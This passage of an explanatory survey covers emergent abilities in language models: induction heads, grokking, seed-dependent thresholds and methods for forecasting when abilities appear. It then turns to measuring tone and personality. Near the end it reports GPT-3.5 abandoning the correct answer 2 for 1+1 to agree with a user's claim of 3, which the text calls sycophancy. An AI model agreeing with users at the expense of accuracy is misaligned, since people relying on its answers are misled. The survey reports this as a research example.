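The fourth test is also needed for tone, because a cutoff can create a jump in friendliness as easily as in arithmetic. Suppose that people rate the warmth of replies from 1 to 7, and that five models of increasing size average 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5. If each model's ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a point, and a researcher counts replies rated above 4.5 as friendly, the share of friendly replies will be about 0.1%, 2%, 16%, 50% and 84%. The averages rise in a straight line, but on a graph of the shares the smallest models would appear to have no friendliness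 at all. Human judgement might also have a cutoff, if people barely notice small differences in warmth but react strongly to a larger one. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they knew of no study that had measured whether this happens.

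## Does anything inside the network change abruptly?

The dispute over metrics concerns how researchers score a model's answers, but they can also examine the network itself, including its parameters and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. If a part of the network that an ability depends on forms suddenly, strict scoring can't fully explain the jump in the score. If that part develops slowly while the score jumps, the jump doesn't reliably show when the model learned the skill.

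Most of the internal evidence comes from following a single network through training. A training step is one round of adjustments to the parameters, and researchers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, after a given number of steps. The 2022 catalogue, by contrast, compared finished models of different sizes. In such a comparison, an ability that models of every size learn suddenly during training could appear to have a threshold in size. If larger models tend to learn it sooner, and all the models stop training after the same number of steps, the larger ones may finish with the ability and the smaller ones without it.

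### Induction heads

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, a head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the weighted average of their contents. These weights are called the head's attention pattern.

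*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated text. Suppose "Mrs Dursley" appears early in a story. When "Mrs" appears again, an induction head looks back to the token that followed the first "Mrs" and raises the probability of "Dursley". This takes two heads in different layers. The first adds to each token a record of the token before it. The induction head then searches for a token whose recorded predecessor matches the current token, and copies it forward. This works even on repeated sequences of random tokens, so the head can't be relying on memorised phrases.

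Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers through training and measured how much each learned from context by comparing its loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. In models with at least two layers, loss on the later token was less than 0.15 lower until about 2.5 billion training tokens. The gap then grew to roughly 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, which covers perhaps 1–2% of a large model's training. Induction heads require at least two layers, and the one-layer transformers never learned much from context.

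Because this measure is a difference between two average losses, strict scoring can't explain the jump. The change also left a visible bump in the overall loss, which averages over every kind of prediction the model makes. After the change, the models made the mistakes that induction heads would cause. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, they became better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

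The researchers ran two experiments to test whether the heads cause the improvement or only appear at the same time. First, they changed the architecture so that a head could find a token by its predecessor as well as by the token itself, which makes induction possible in a single layer. One-layer models then learned from context, and deeper models did so earlier in training than they had without the change. Second, they removed individual heads from small trained models. In models made only of attention layers, almost all the learning from context came from the induction heads.

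The evidence for large models is weaker because Olsson and colleagues didn't remove heads from them, had as few as 15 checkpoints to compare, and trained each model only once. They suggest the cause could instead be that models learn at this point to combine the work of different layers, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits at the same time.

Later work examined the change more closely in small transformers. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss on a simple task drops suddenly to almost zero just as the induction circuits form. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified transformer in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* and found that the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length roughly quadruples the time.

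Induction heads are good evidence of an abrupt change during training, but not much evidence of a size threshold, because models of very different sizes ended up with about the same advantage from context. The only size requirement was that a model have at least two layers.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later becomes able to solve new ones. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens in between. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all of these right while failing on the rest. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training examples), its accuracy on the unseen pairs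 rose to nearly 100%.

By examining the parameters, they found that the network had learned to add by rotating. It turns each number a into a rotation by the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. Two rotations in a row give the angle for a + b. For every possible answer c, the network then computes

cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. A single wave is almost as high for some wrong answers, so the network adds together waves for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 20, the correct answer is 7. If the five waves have equal weight, they add up to 5 for the answer 7 and to about −2 for the answer 8. When Nanda and colleagues removed any of the five waves, the loss rose sharply. When they removed everything else, it fell by 70%.

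This let them measure progress that the test score didn't show. They calculated the network's loss using only the five waves, and its loss on the training examples using everything except those waves. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training examples and didn't use the waves. From then until epoch 9,400, it relied on them more and more, yet its ordinary training and test losses barely moved. The network had built the working circuit well before its test loss plunged, which happened only after epoch 9,400, when weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, removed the memorised answers.

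The test loss is a continuous metric, and it also fell suddenly. A jump can therefore show up on a continuous metric even when the learning behind it was gradual, so the fourth test of emergence is weaker than it first appears. The test rules out jumps that come only from the choice of metric, but researchers have to look inside the network to find out when it learned something.

Nanda and colleagues found their measures by analysing a fully trained network, so they couldn't have used them to predict the jump, and they write that they have no general way of telling in advance when such changes will happen. Grokking also didn't occur without weight decay or a similar constraint. With enough training examples the delay disappeared, and training and test loss fell sharply together. Language models train on far more varied data and see much of it only once, so long memorisation followed by sudden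 generalisation may not be typical of them.

Networks simpler than transformers also learn the rotation method. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies it in a two-layer network and attributes it to a "lottery ticket mechanism", in which some parts of the network get an advantage from their random starting values.

### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

If a model learns skills suddenly, its loss might be expected to fall in steps, but it falls smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose a way to reconcile the two. They suppose that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A model either has a given quantum or lacks it. Training picks them up in order of usefulness, and their usefulness follows a power law, so that the k-th quantum matters for a share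 of tokens

p(k) ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. In the simplest version, each token depends on one quantum. The model has a loss of b on the token if it lacks that quantum and a lower loss of a if it has it. After it has learned the first n, its average loss is

L(n) = a + (b − a) · (the share of tokens that need a quantum beyond the n-th)

For a small example, take α = 1, b = 4 and a = 1.

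| Quanta learned | Share of tokens that need an unlearned quantum | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 2.18 |
| 10 | 5.8% | 1.17 |
| 100 | 0.60% | 1.018 |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 1.0018 |

From 10 quanta onwards, each tenfold increase in the number learned cuts the part of the loss above 1 to about a tenth, which is a power law. The hundredth quantum matters for only about 6 tokens in 100,000, so learning it lowers the average loss by less than 0.0002. On those tokens, however, the loss drops from 4 to 1 at once, and the probability of the correct token rises from 2% to 37%. A test made up of such tokens would show a jump that is too small to see in the average loss.

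If a network's capacity limits how many quanta it can hold, the jump happens at a particular model size. For example, if each quantum takes up a million parameters, the hundredth will appear in models with 100 million. Scores should rise suddenly on a benchmark that depends on one quantum, or on several close together in the order, and gradually on one that depends on quanta scattered through the order.

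Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task that fits their assumptions. It consisted of 500 small puzzles, some much more common than others. Their networks learned each puzzle suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

The results for real language were less clear. Michaud and his co-authors compared models of different sizes from Pythia, a public family trained on the same data, and tracked the loss on individual tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at a single model size, but on most it dropped at several. They take this to mean that most tokens depend on many quanta. They also tried to find the quanta by grouping tokens that seem to use the same parameters. The sizes of the groups fell off with a slope of about −1.24, where the theory predicts −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the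 theory but is a weak test of it.

They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and accept that a smooth process might explain gradual improvement more simply. They also acknowledge that the sudden drops on single tokens might be noise, because they had only one training run at each size.

If they are right, tone is unlikely to appear suddenly during pretraining. A consistently warm reply probably draws on many skills, such as choosing words and recognising that someone is upset, and a behaviour that depends on many skills should develop gradually.

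### A threshold as a rising chance of success

Repeated training runs can separate noise from real jumps. Zhao and colleagues, whose counting networks gave both smooth and sudden curves depending on their random starting point, also trained networks on addition. They used 200 random seeds for each network size, where a seed fixes the random choices in a training run. The networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on adding 40-digit numbers.

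At many network sizes, some runs had learned a method that works on longer numbers and others had not, with few in between. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy of those runs both rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

A made-up example shows how this creates an apparent threshold. A successful run scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Averaged over many runs, the scores rise in a straight line, from 22% to 39%, 56% and 73%. The most common score at each size is 5%, 5%, 90% and 90%. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 54% chance of getting a graph with a single clean jump, and the size at which it appears is a matter of chance. The jump reflects a real difference in ability between the models, not an artefact of scoring,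 but a smaller model could also have succeeded.

There can still be a true minimum network size for an ability. In the addition experiments, highly successful runs appeared suddenly once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Training only one network at each size would usually have led to too high an estimate of the minimum.

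A change in the chance that a training run succeeds can also explain why scores on some tasks get worse before they get better. Strict scoring alone can't explain this. As Zhao and colleagues made the networks wider, average accuracy on the counting task fell over part of the range and then recovered. The successful runs kept getting better as width increased, but fewer runs succeeded in that part of the range.

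Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers used a cheaper substitute. They took Qwen2.5, a family of public models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on news articles mixed with questions from the MMLU exam. They repeated this with 80 random seeds for the 0.5-billion-parameter version. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored close to zero. At a 10% share, the runs split into one cluster near zero and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above a 20% share, all runs scored about 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently reached that level with a share of only 10%. The runs also split into clusters by their loss on the exam questions, although their training losses were spread smoothly around a single peak.

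The experiment is weaker evidence about knowledge than the exam's name suggests, because a score near zero means that the model isn't answering in the multiple-choice format at all. The clusters therefore differ mainly in whether a run learned the format. The models were also recovering an ability they had before the reset, which may be easier than learning it for the first time.

In a third experiment, small transformers trained from scratch had to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules: move the main auxiliary verb to the front, which is correct in English, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. From "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the second gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" With one mixture of training data, networks with three layers mostly scored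 around 70% on sentences that tell the rules apart, so they followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored zero.

The larger networks were more consistent, but which rule they followed still depended on chance. If the same is true of traits, two models with the same size and training data could develop different ones. A graph of warmth against size with only one model at each point then couldn't separate the effect of size from chance variation.

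### Learning where to look

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal event that separates successful runs from failed ones. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and ten training runs from different seeds at each size. Each run has 154 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart, up to step 143,000.

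They tested four simple skills. The first was copying a string that had already appeared, down to its last token. The second was completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text (for example, "atten" with "tion"). The third was supplying the next number in a numbered list. The fourth was indirect object identification, in which the model must work out from a sentence about two people, John and Mary, which of them to name at the end. They counted a skill as present from the first checkpoint where the correct token was the model's most likely prediction.

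Because of chance, runs of the same size learned the copying task at widely different points in training, and some of the smaller models never learned it. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned it. Larger models learned it earlier on average. Indirect object identification was harder, and most runs tend to lack it even at around 124 million parameters. Success on one example doesn't guarantee success on others. When Baherwani and colleagues tested the largest models on several copying examples, only seven of the ten runs solved them all.

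"Most likely prediction" is a strict criterion, so they also plotted the probability of the correct token, which stayed very low and then shot up between one checkpoint and the next. The abruptness is therefore real at a resolution of about 1,000 steps (less than 1% of training), but what happened within those steps is unknown.

At the same time, the attention patterns of several heads changed. In the copying task, two heads that had spread their attention almost evenly began to focus, one on the previous token and the other on the token to be copied. To test whether this caused the improvement, the researchers took the last checkpoint without the skill and replaced only the attention patterns of chosen heads with those from the next checkpoint, a technique called patching. Patching up to 16 heads recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, and patching more heads had a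 stronger effect. The earlier model could already do most of the rest of the task and only needed to attend to the right tokens.

The result calls for some caution because the heads were picked by how much patching each one helped on the same example, which favours a strong result. The important heads also varied between copying examples. On average, pairs of examples shared 23% of the heads involved, compared with about 5% for heads chosen at random. The examples seem to share some machinery, but each also has its own, and the skill appeared at different times for different examples.

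Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so the researchers also built artificial tasks for which they knew it. In one, the model receives 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each output bit depends on whether three particular input bits contain an odd number of ones, and the model has to learn which three. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped. In the drop that the researchers examined closely, two attention heads had just started attending to the right bits for one of the outputs. When the researchers biased every head's attention towards the correct positions, the model learned the task almost immediately.

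Longer inputs made the search harder. With 32 bits, the models did not succeed within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on just one bit or on all of them. In another task, each new cell in a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. A model made no progress on this task in 10,000 steps when the row had 512 cells. With the push, it got past the plateau in about 100 steps, whatever the length of the row.

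These results suggest why Zhao and colleagues found a rising chance of success. More attention heads improved learning on both artificial tasks. Baherwani and colleagues think this is because each head searches separately for a useful pattern, so a larger model has more chances to find one before training ends. Adding parameters isn't enough by itself, since extra layers made the task with random bits harder, and networks with 8 or 12 layers couldn't learn it in the time allowed.

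### From small models to large ones

All the interventions described here involved small models or simple skills. The Pythia models in the patching experiments have fewer than a billion parameters, while most entries in the 2022 catalogue concern models with tens or hundreds of billions. None of these studies traces what changed inside a large model when it rose above chance on MMLU or began to benefit from chain-of-thought prompting. Nor do they trace what happens at the loss threshold that Du and colleagues found.

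Olsson and colleagues argue for some continuity between small and large models. Their large models had the same bump in the loss as the small ones, formed induction heads in the same window of training, and gained about as much from context. They would expect a different mechanism to show up in at least one of these measurements. But they point out that larger models have more heads and so more room for other circuits, which might account for more of the change than induction heads do. One large model had induction heads that matched words across English, French and German, so a head that copies text can also do more sophisticated work.

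It's also easier to find a sudden change in a task that depends on one circuit. Law exam questions draw on many facts and skills, which a model may learn at different times. The results from small models show that transformers can learn suddenly and that this can produce thresholds in model size, but they don't show how many of the jumps in large models happened this way.

### A stricter meaning of emergence

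Complexity scientists might want more than a complete explanation of a sudden change. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell count a sudden or surprising jump as emergence only if it comes with a simpler description of the system. An engineer, for example, can describe the flow of water by its pressure and mass without tracking individual molecules. To meet this standard for a language model, researchers would need to find simplified variables inside the network that explain how it performs a task without tracking individual parameters.

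Krakauer and his co-authors list five conditions for emergence, at least some of which should hold. In the first two, the system takes on a new organisation that a simpler description can capture, either as it grows or at a sharp transition like the freezing of water. The others are that the system uses compressed internal representations, that it discovers basic elements it can combine to produce the regularities in its data, and that what it learns on one task helps it with others. Emergence is harder to establish in language models because training adjusts every parameter to fit a huge amount of human text. If the text has in effect programmed an ability into the model, Krakauer and his co-authors would call the ability learned or engineered rather than emergent.

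Few abilities have been seriously tested against this standard. The best-known case is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Another group described what looks like a compressed model of the game as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and his co-authors see only weak evidence that the network uses the representation to choose legal moves. They see a candidate in a study where a language model's loss fell as it acquired an internal representation of syntax. They are more persuaded by work on an image network whose internal statistics changed form just as its performance began to improve again. They say it isn't clear that the jumps in the abilities catalogued in 2022 reflect any reorganisation.

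Grokking seems to come close, though it isn't among their cases. Five waves describe the network's method for adding numbers, and the network does better when researchers remove everything else. But this is a very narrow skill, and whether it counts as emergent in this sense would not depend on how suddenly the test results improved.

The patching experiments can also be read differently under this standard. Krakauer and his co-authors note that a computer program may do nothing useful until someone adds the last missing loop, and that the resulting leap in performance doesn't make it emergent. A model that lacks only the right attention patterns can likewise acquire a skill suddenly, and the change inside it can be real, without meeting their definition of emergence.

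## Can the appearance of an ability be forecast from smaller models?

Researchers who study the internal workings of networks have mostly explained abilities after they appeared. Developers planning an expensive training run and governments worried about dangerous abilities want to know beforehand what a model will be able to do.

Forecasting also tests both sides of the dispute over metrics. If models improve smoothly and strict scoring hides it, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023, then sensitive enough measurements of small models should predict when the score will rise. If abilities are unpredictable in the sense of Wei and colleagues, such forecasts should fail. A successful forecast is strong evidence against unpredictability, but a failure is weaker evidence for it because the forecaster may have measured the wrong thing.

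### Sampling until an answer is right

A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will almost always score zero on an ordinary test. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measure such low success rates with a method called PassUntil. It samples answers to a question from the model until r of them are correct, then estimates the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of attempts. They set r to 1 or 2 and limit K to about 100,000.

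With r = 1, the estimate is rough and tends to be too high. If the true rate is one in 1,000, 1/K averages about seven in 1,000. The estimate can still distinguish between weak models that would all score zero on an ordinary test.

To turn these rates into a forecast, Hu and colleagues assume that the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power of the number of parameters N. The success rate is then

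success rate ≈ exp(−c · N^(−α))

which is the same curve that makes exact match look like a jump. Taking logarithms twice gives

ln(−ln(success rate)) = ln c − α · ln N

so the points lie on a straight line, which a forecaster can extend. Suppose that a model with 100 million parameters succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and one with a billion succeeds once in 100. The line then gives about 16% at 10 billion parameters and 48% at 100 billion, although an ordinary test might have shown zero for the first model and close to it for the second.

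The researchers trained two series of models, one on code and one on a mixture of code and other text. They fitted curves to the results of models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, then used them to forecast the success rate of a model with 2.4 billion parameters. Each question had its own curve, because models improve on easy questions earlier than on hard ones. For questions where small models succeeded too rarely, the researchers used the loss on the correct answer.

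| Task | Training data | Forecast | Actual | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | Code | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | Mixture | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Working out dates | Mixture | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Naming a film from emojis | Mixture | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The paper's abstract gives only the 0.05% figure, which is the best of the four. The forecast was worst for the emoji task, the one BIG-bench's contributors had presented as emergent. The forecasts also cover only a small increase in compute. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the 2.4-billion-parameter model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the 1.5-billion-parameter one, and even its best success rate was 6%. The experiment therefore shows that improvement is measurable and fairly regular when success rates are near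 zero, but it doesn't reach the steep part of the curve.

Some tasks departed from the formula even at this resolution. Hu and colleagues tried eight tasks in which the model must pick up a deliberately odd pattern from the prompt. On five of them, success rose faster than the formula allows as the models grew. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues call the faster rise "accelerated emergence" and prove that a chain of reasoning steps can't cause it if each step follows the formula, since the hardest step eventually slows the whole chain down. They suggest instead that a network contains several circuits that could solve the task, and that a circuit that is useless in small models overtakes the others in larger ones. A curve based on two circuits fitted the results better, but they fitted it afterwards and call their test of the idea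 superficial. If they are right, smooth, measurable progress in small models can still mislead a forecaster, because it comes from a different circuit than the one that takes over in larger models.

### Fine-tuning to bring the onset forward

PassUntil doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide small gains. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found a method that works even when every available model scores no better than chance. They train the small models further on examples of the task, which makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. The more examples they use, the weaker the model can be. They use this trend to estimate where the ability would appear with almost no examples, as when a model sees only a few in its prompt.

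They measure scale by pretraining loss L and describe accuracy as a flat line that bends upwards at a threshold E:

accuracy = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

Here B is the accuracy before the bend and A is the slope after it. The threshold depends on the number of training examples D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

After fitting k, α and C, the researchers set D to the number of examples in the prompt to find the loss at which an ordinary model should start to improve.

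They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a public family of models, by fitting the curve to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and checking it against checkpoints of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss threshold. They then removed the stronger checkpoints from the fit to see how far ahead the method worked. It could forecast abilities that appeared at up to 4.3 times the compute of the strongest remaining checkpoint on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. The larger models already existed, so nobody had to commit to a forecast before seeing the result.

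Snell and colleagues made one real forecast, for a set of difficult programming problems called APPS. Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved almost none of them, and the 70-billion-parameter version solved only 0.16%. The researchers estimated that a larger LLaMA 2 would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger LLaMA 2 to check this against. A small error in loss can change such a forecast a lot, since the threshold was only about 0.15 below the 70-billion model's loss, yet reaching it would take, by their estimate, more than four times as many parameters.

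Snell and colleagues also found that MMLU and CommonsenseQA still have a threshold under a continuous metric, which agrees with Du and colleagues' result for MMLU. So such a threshold can be real, and it can be predicted within a factor of about four in compute. The method requires a good set of training examples, and Snell and colleagues doubt that it will work as well for tasks that combine many skills, such as acting as an agent. They also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change in the network or only brings out an ability that is already there.

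### One curve for many families

Most model families have only three to five sizes, so a steep but smooth curve can easily look like a jump. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) filled the gaps by pooling 77 public base models from 21 families. Some families gain more ability from the same compute than others, so the paper compared models by their scores on eight benchmarks instead of by compute alone. Three combinations of these scores explained about 97% of the variation between models, and the first, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80%. Within a family, this general ability rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute.

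If S stands for a model's three capability scores, accuracy on a new task is approximately

accuracy ≈ σ(β · S + α), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve. Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the results of weaker models and used it to predict those of stronger ones on four tasks from the 2022 catalogue: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The results followed smooth curves, and the predictions were much more accurate than those based on compute. The researchers published their fitted curves in May 2024, before many of the models used to test them were released. By September they had checked the curves against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and they report that the predictions held up.

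This is good evidence that some of the original jumps were steep curves that looked like jumps because too few models were tested. S comes from the model's own benchmark scores, so forecasting a new model's performance requires either training it and testing it on other tasks first, or forecasting those scores from compute within its family. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their laws don't apply directly to pretraining decisions. Fitting their curves also requires some models that already score slightly above chance on the task.

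Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, also start from compute. They estimate how high scores can get with a given amount of pretraining compute and current post-training, rather than predicting any particular model's score.

### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo later worked with a larger team to find where a predictable loss turns into an unpredictable score. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how the score is calculated for five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The calculation begins with the log probability of the correct answer among everything the model could write next. The evaluator converts this to a probability, divides it by the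 total probability of the listed options, and marks the question right if the correct option has the largest share.

On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the probability a model gave to the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. Dividing that probability by the total for all the listed options reduced the share to about 40%, and accuracy correlated with compute even less. The Brier score didn't help, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

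Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly over three wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the model is right. If it all goes to one wrong option, the model is wrong. A forecaster who knows exactly how the 0.4 will grow still can't tell whether the model will be right. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because shifts of probability between wrong options change the answer only when one of them is close to overtaking the correct option, and these changes needn't cancel out.

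Wei and colleagues found that LaMDA's loss on the wrong options fell along with its loss on the right one, so the loss on the right option alone was not enough to forecast accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest also forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question. They found that this probability usually rises with that of the correct option, but with a spread of several orders of magnitude, so it is unclear whether it can be forecast accurately.

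### How often the trends hold

We can't infer from successful forecasts of a few chosen tasks how well the method would work on a task picked at random. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or rose sharply after a flat stretch.

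The 39% figure depends partly on how Lourie and colleagues define "predictable". They count a task as predictable if its score is a straight-line function of a simple transformation of the loss, so they class an S-shaped curve as irregular. Ruan and colleagues, however, extrapolated such curves with some success. Neither method would work for tasks that show no trend or whose scores fall.

They also found that trends depend on details of the set-up. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one project but improved steadily in another, which differed in the number of answer options, among other things. When they compared two sets of training text, the better one for a conversational question-answering task depended on whether they measured loss on web pages or on code. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) offers a partial explanation, citing evidence that loss tracks ability well across changes in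 size, architecture and even tokenizer, provided the pretraining data stay the same. Forecasts should therefore be most reliable within a single training recipe, though chance differences between runs still add some error.

Other researchers are more optimistic. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted accuracy at up to 6.7 times the training budget of their smaller experiments. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that average loss omits useful information and that a network given individual token probabilities and a model's past scores can predict accuracy better.

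A newer method from Stanford borrows from the design of school exams. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, give every model an ability θ and every question a difficulty z, along with a number d for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The probability of a correct answer is

p = σ(d · (θ − z))

and θ rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Once earlier models' answers have fixed d and z, 50 well-chosen questions per benchmark are enough to estimate a new model's θ. The ten benchmarks in the study have 37,682 questions in total. The researchers used small models to predict which of two training datasets would give the better model with one billion parameters. Their method matched the best older one on three benchmarks and beat it on four. On BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande it found no useful trend, apparently because nearly all the questions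 were equally difficult.

Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026) suggests that the method could save millions of dollars in training costs. The method cuts the number of questions by 99%, but developers still have to train the small models. The method is also of little use for an ability that no model has yet. Truong and colleagues could predict a model's results on hard questions from its answers to easy ones only because they had already worked out how difficult the hard questions were from other models' answers.

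### A steady index and a sudden benchmark

Recent progress shows the same contrast between smooth totals and abrupt parts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. The best model's score on the index has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, according to figures Epoch AI published up to September 2026. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, rose from 0.50% to 62.7% over six months of 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, obtained the 62.7% score in September using its standard set-up for comparing models.

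These figures track change over calendar time, and the models came from different companies and differed in training data, post-training and much else, so the rise doesn't show that ARC-AGI-3 has a threshold in model size. But a score near zero is of little use for forecasting. In March, someone could have extended the index by six months with reasonable confidence, but would have had almost no basis for predicting that the ARC-AGI-3 score would rise from 0.50% to 62.7%.

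Within a single model family, forecasters can predict loss and broad averages well. They can often predict performance on a particular task once models have begun to succeed at it, and Snell and colleagues mention that OpenAI did so for GPT-4 using models with a thousandth of its compute. Before models begin to succeed, the best demonstrated forecasts extend only to models with about four times the compute, on a handful of benchmarks. That range is too short for a developer who wants several years' warning of a dangerous ability, and none of these methods applies to an ability that nobody has thought to test.

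In principle, the methods could also forecast a trait such as warmth. Hu and colleagues point out that "passing" could mean writing a reply that a judge prefers, rather than giving the one correct answer. A researcher could sample replies from small models until a judge called one warm, and plot how the rate of warm replies changes with model size, though the forecast's accuracy would depend on the judge's.

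## How are tone and personality measured in a language model?

To test whether friendliness appears suddenly at a certain model size, researchers need a friendliness score for every model they compare. They can give each model a personality questionnaire, ask it what it would do in an imagined situation, or rate its replies to ordinary requests. These methods can give different results for the same model, and careless scoring with any of them can suggest a threshold that doesn't exist.

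### Tone, traits and the Big Five

Tone is the manner of a reply, as distinct from its content. "No, that file is locked" and "Good idea, but I'm afraid that file is locked" give the user the same information in different tones. A trait persists over many replies, and a personality is a set of traits that stay consistent across situations. One warm reply is therefore weak evidence about a model's personality. Researchers can use these words for models without implying any inner experience.

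*AIs have 'personalities'* (Triantoro, 2026) separates designed personality, which developers build in through training, instructions and safety settings, from perceived personality, which users experience. The two don't always match. A model meant to be helpful may strike users as flattering, and one meant to be neutral may seem cold. Researchers therefore need to measure a model's replies rather than rely on its developer's description.

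Psychologists often describe human personality with five broad traits, the Big Five: openness (curiosity about new ideas), conscientiousness (being organised and dependable), extraversion (being sociable and talkative), agreeableness (being kind, trusting and cooperative) and neuroticism (being prone to worry and low moods). They settled on these five because people's descriptions of themselves and others tend to cluster this way. People who call themselves talkative, for example, usually call themselves outgoing too, but a model's answers don't necessarily cluster in the same way.

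Agreeableness is the trait closest to friendliness, but it also covers a readiness to give in. Science News' *Are AI chatbot ‘personalities’ in the eye of the beholder?* describes how Yang "Sunny" Lu, a computer scientist at the University of Houston, asked GPT-3.5 to add 1 and 1. It answered 2, but when she wrote that her professor said 3, it apologised and agreed with the professor. Lu uses this as an example of agreeableness. It is also sycophancy, meaning agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or candour. A model can be warm without being sycophantic, so a single agreeableness score may combine two tendencies that a researcher would want to measure separately.

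### Questionnaires written for people

The Big Five Inventory (BFI) is a list of 44 short statements about oneself, which people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The score for a trait is the average of the answers to its statements. Some statements describe the opposite of the trait, so the researcher subtracts those answers from 6 before averaging. For example, if a model answers 4 to a statement about being helpful and 2 to one about finding fault with others, both count as 4 for agreeableness. The IPIP-NEO works the same way but has 300 statements in its full version.

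To test a model, researchers put each statement in a prompt and ask for a number. They usually repeat the question, because a model's output can vary between runs.

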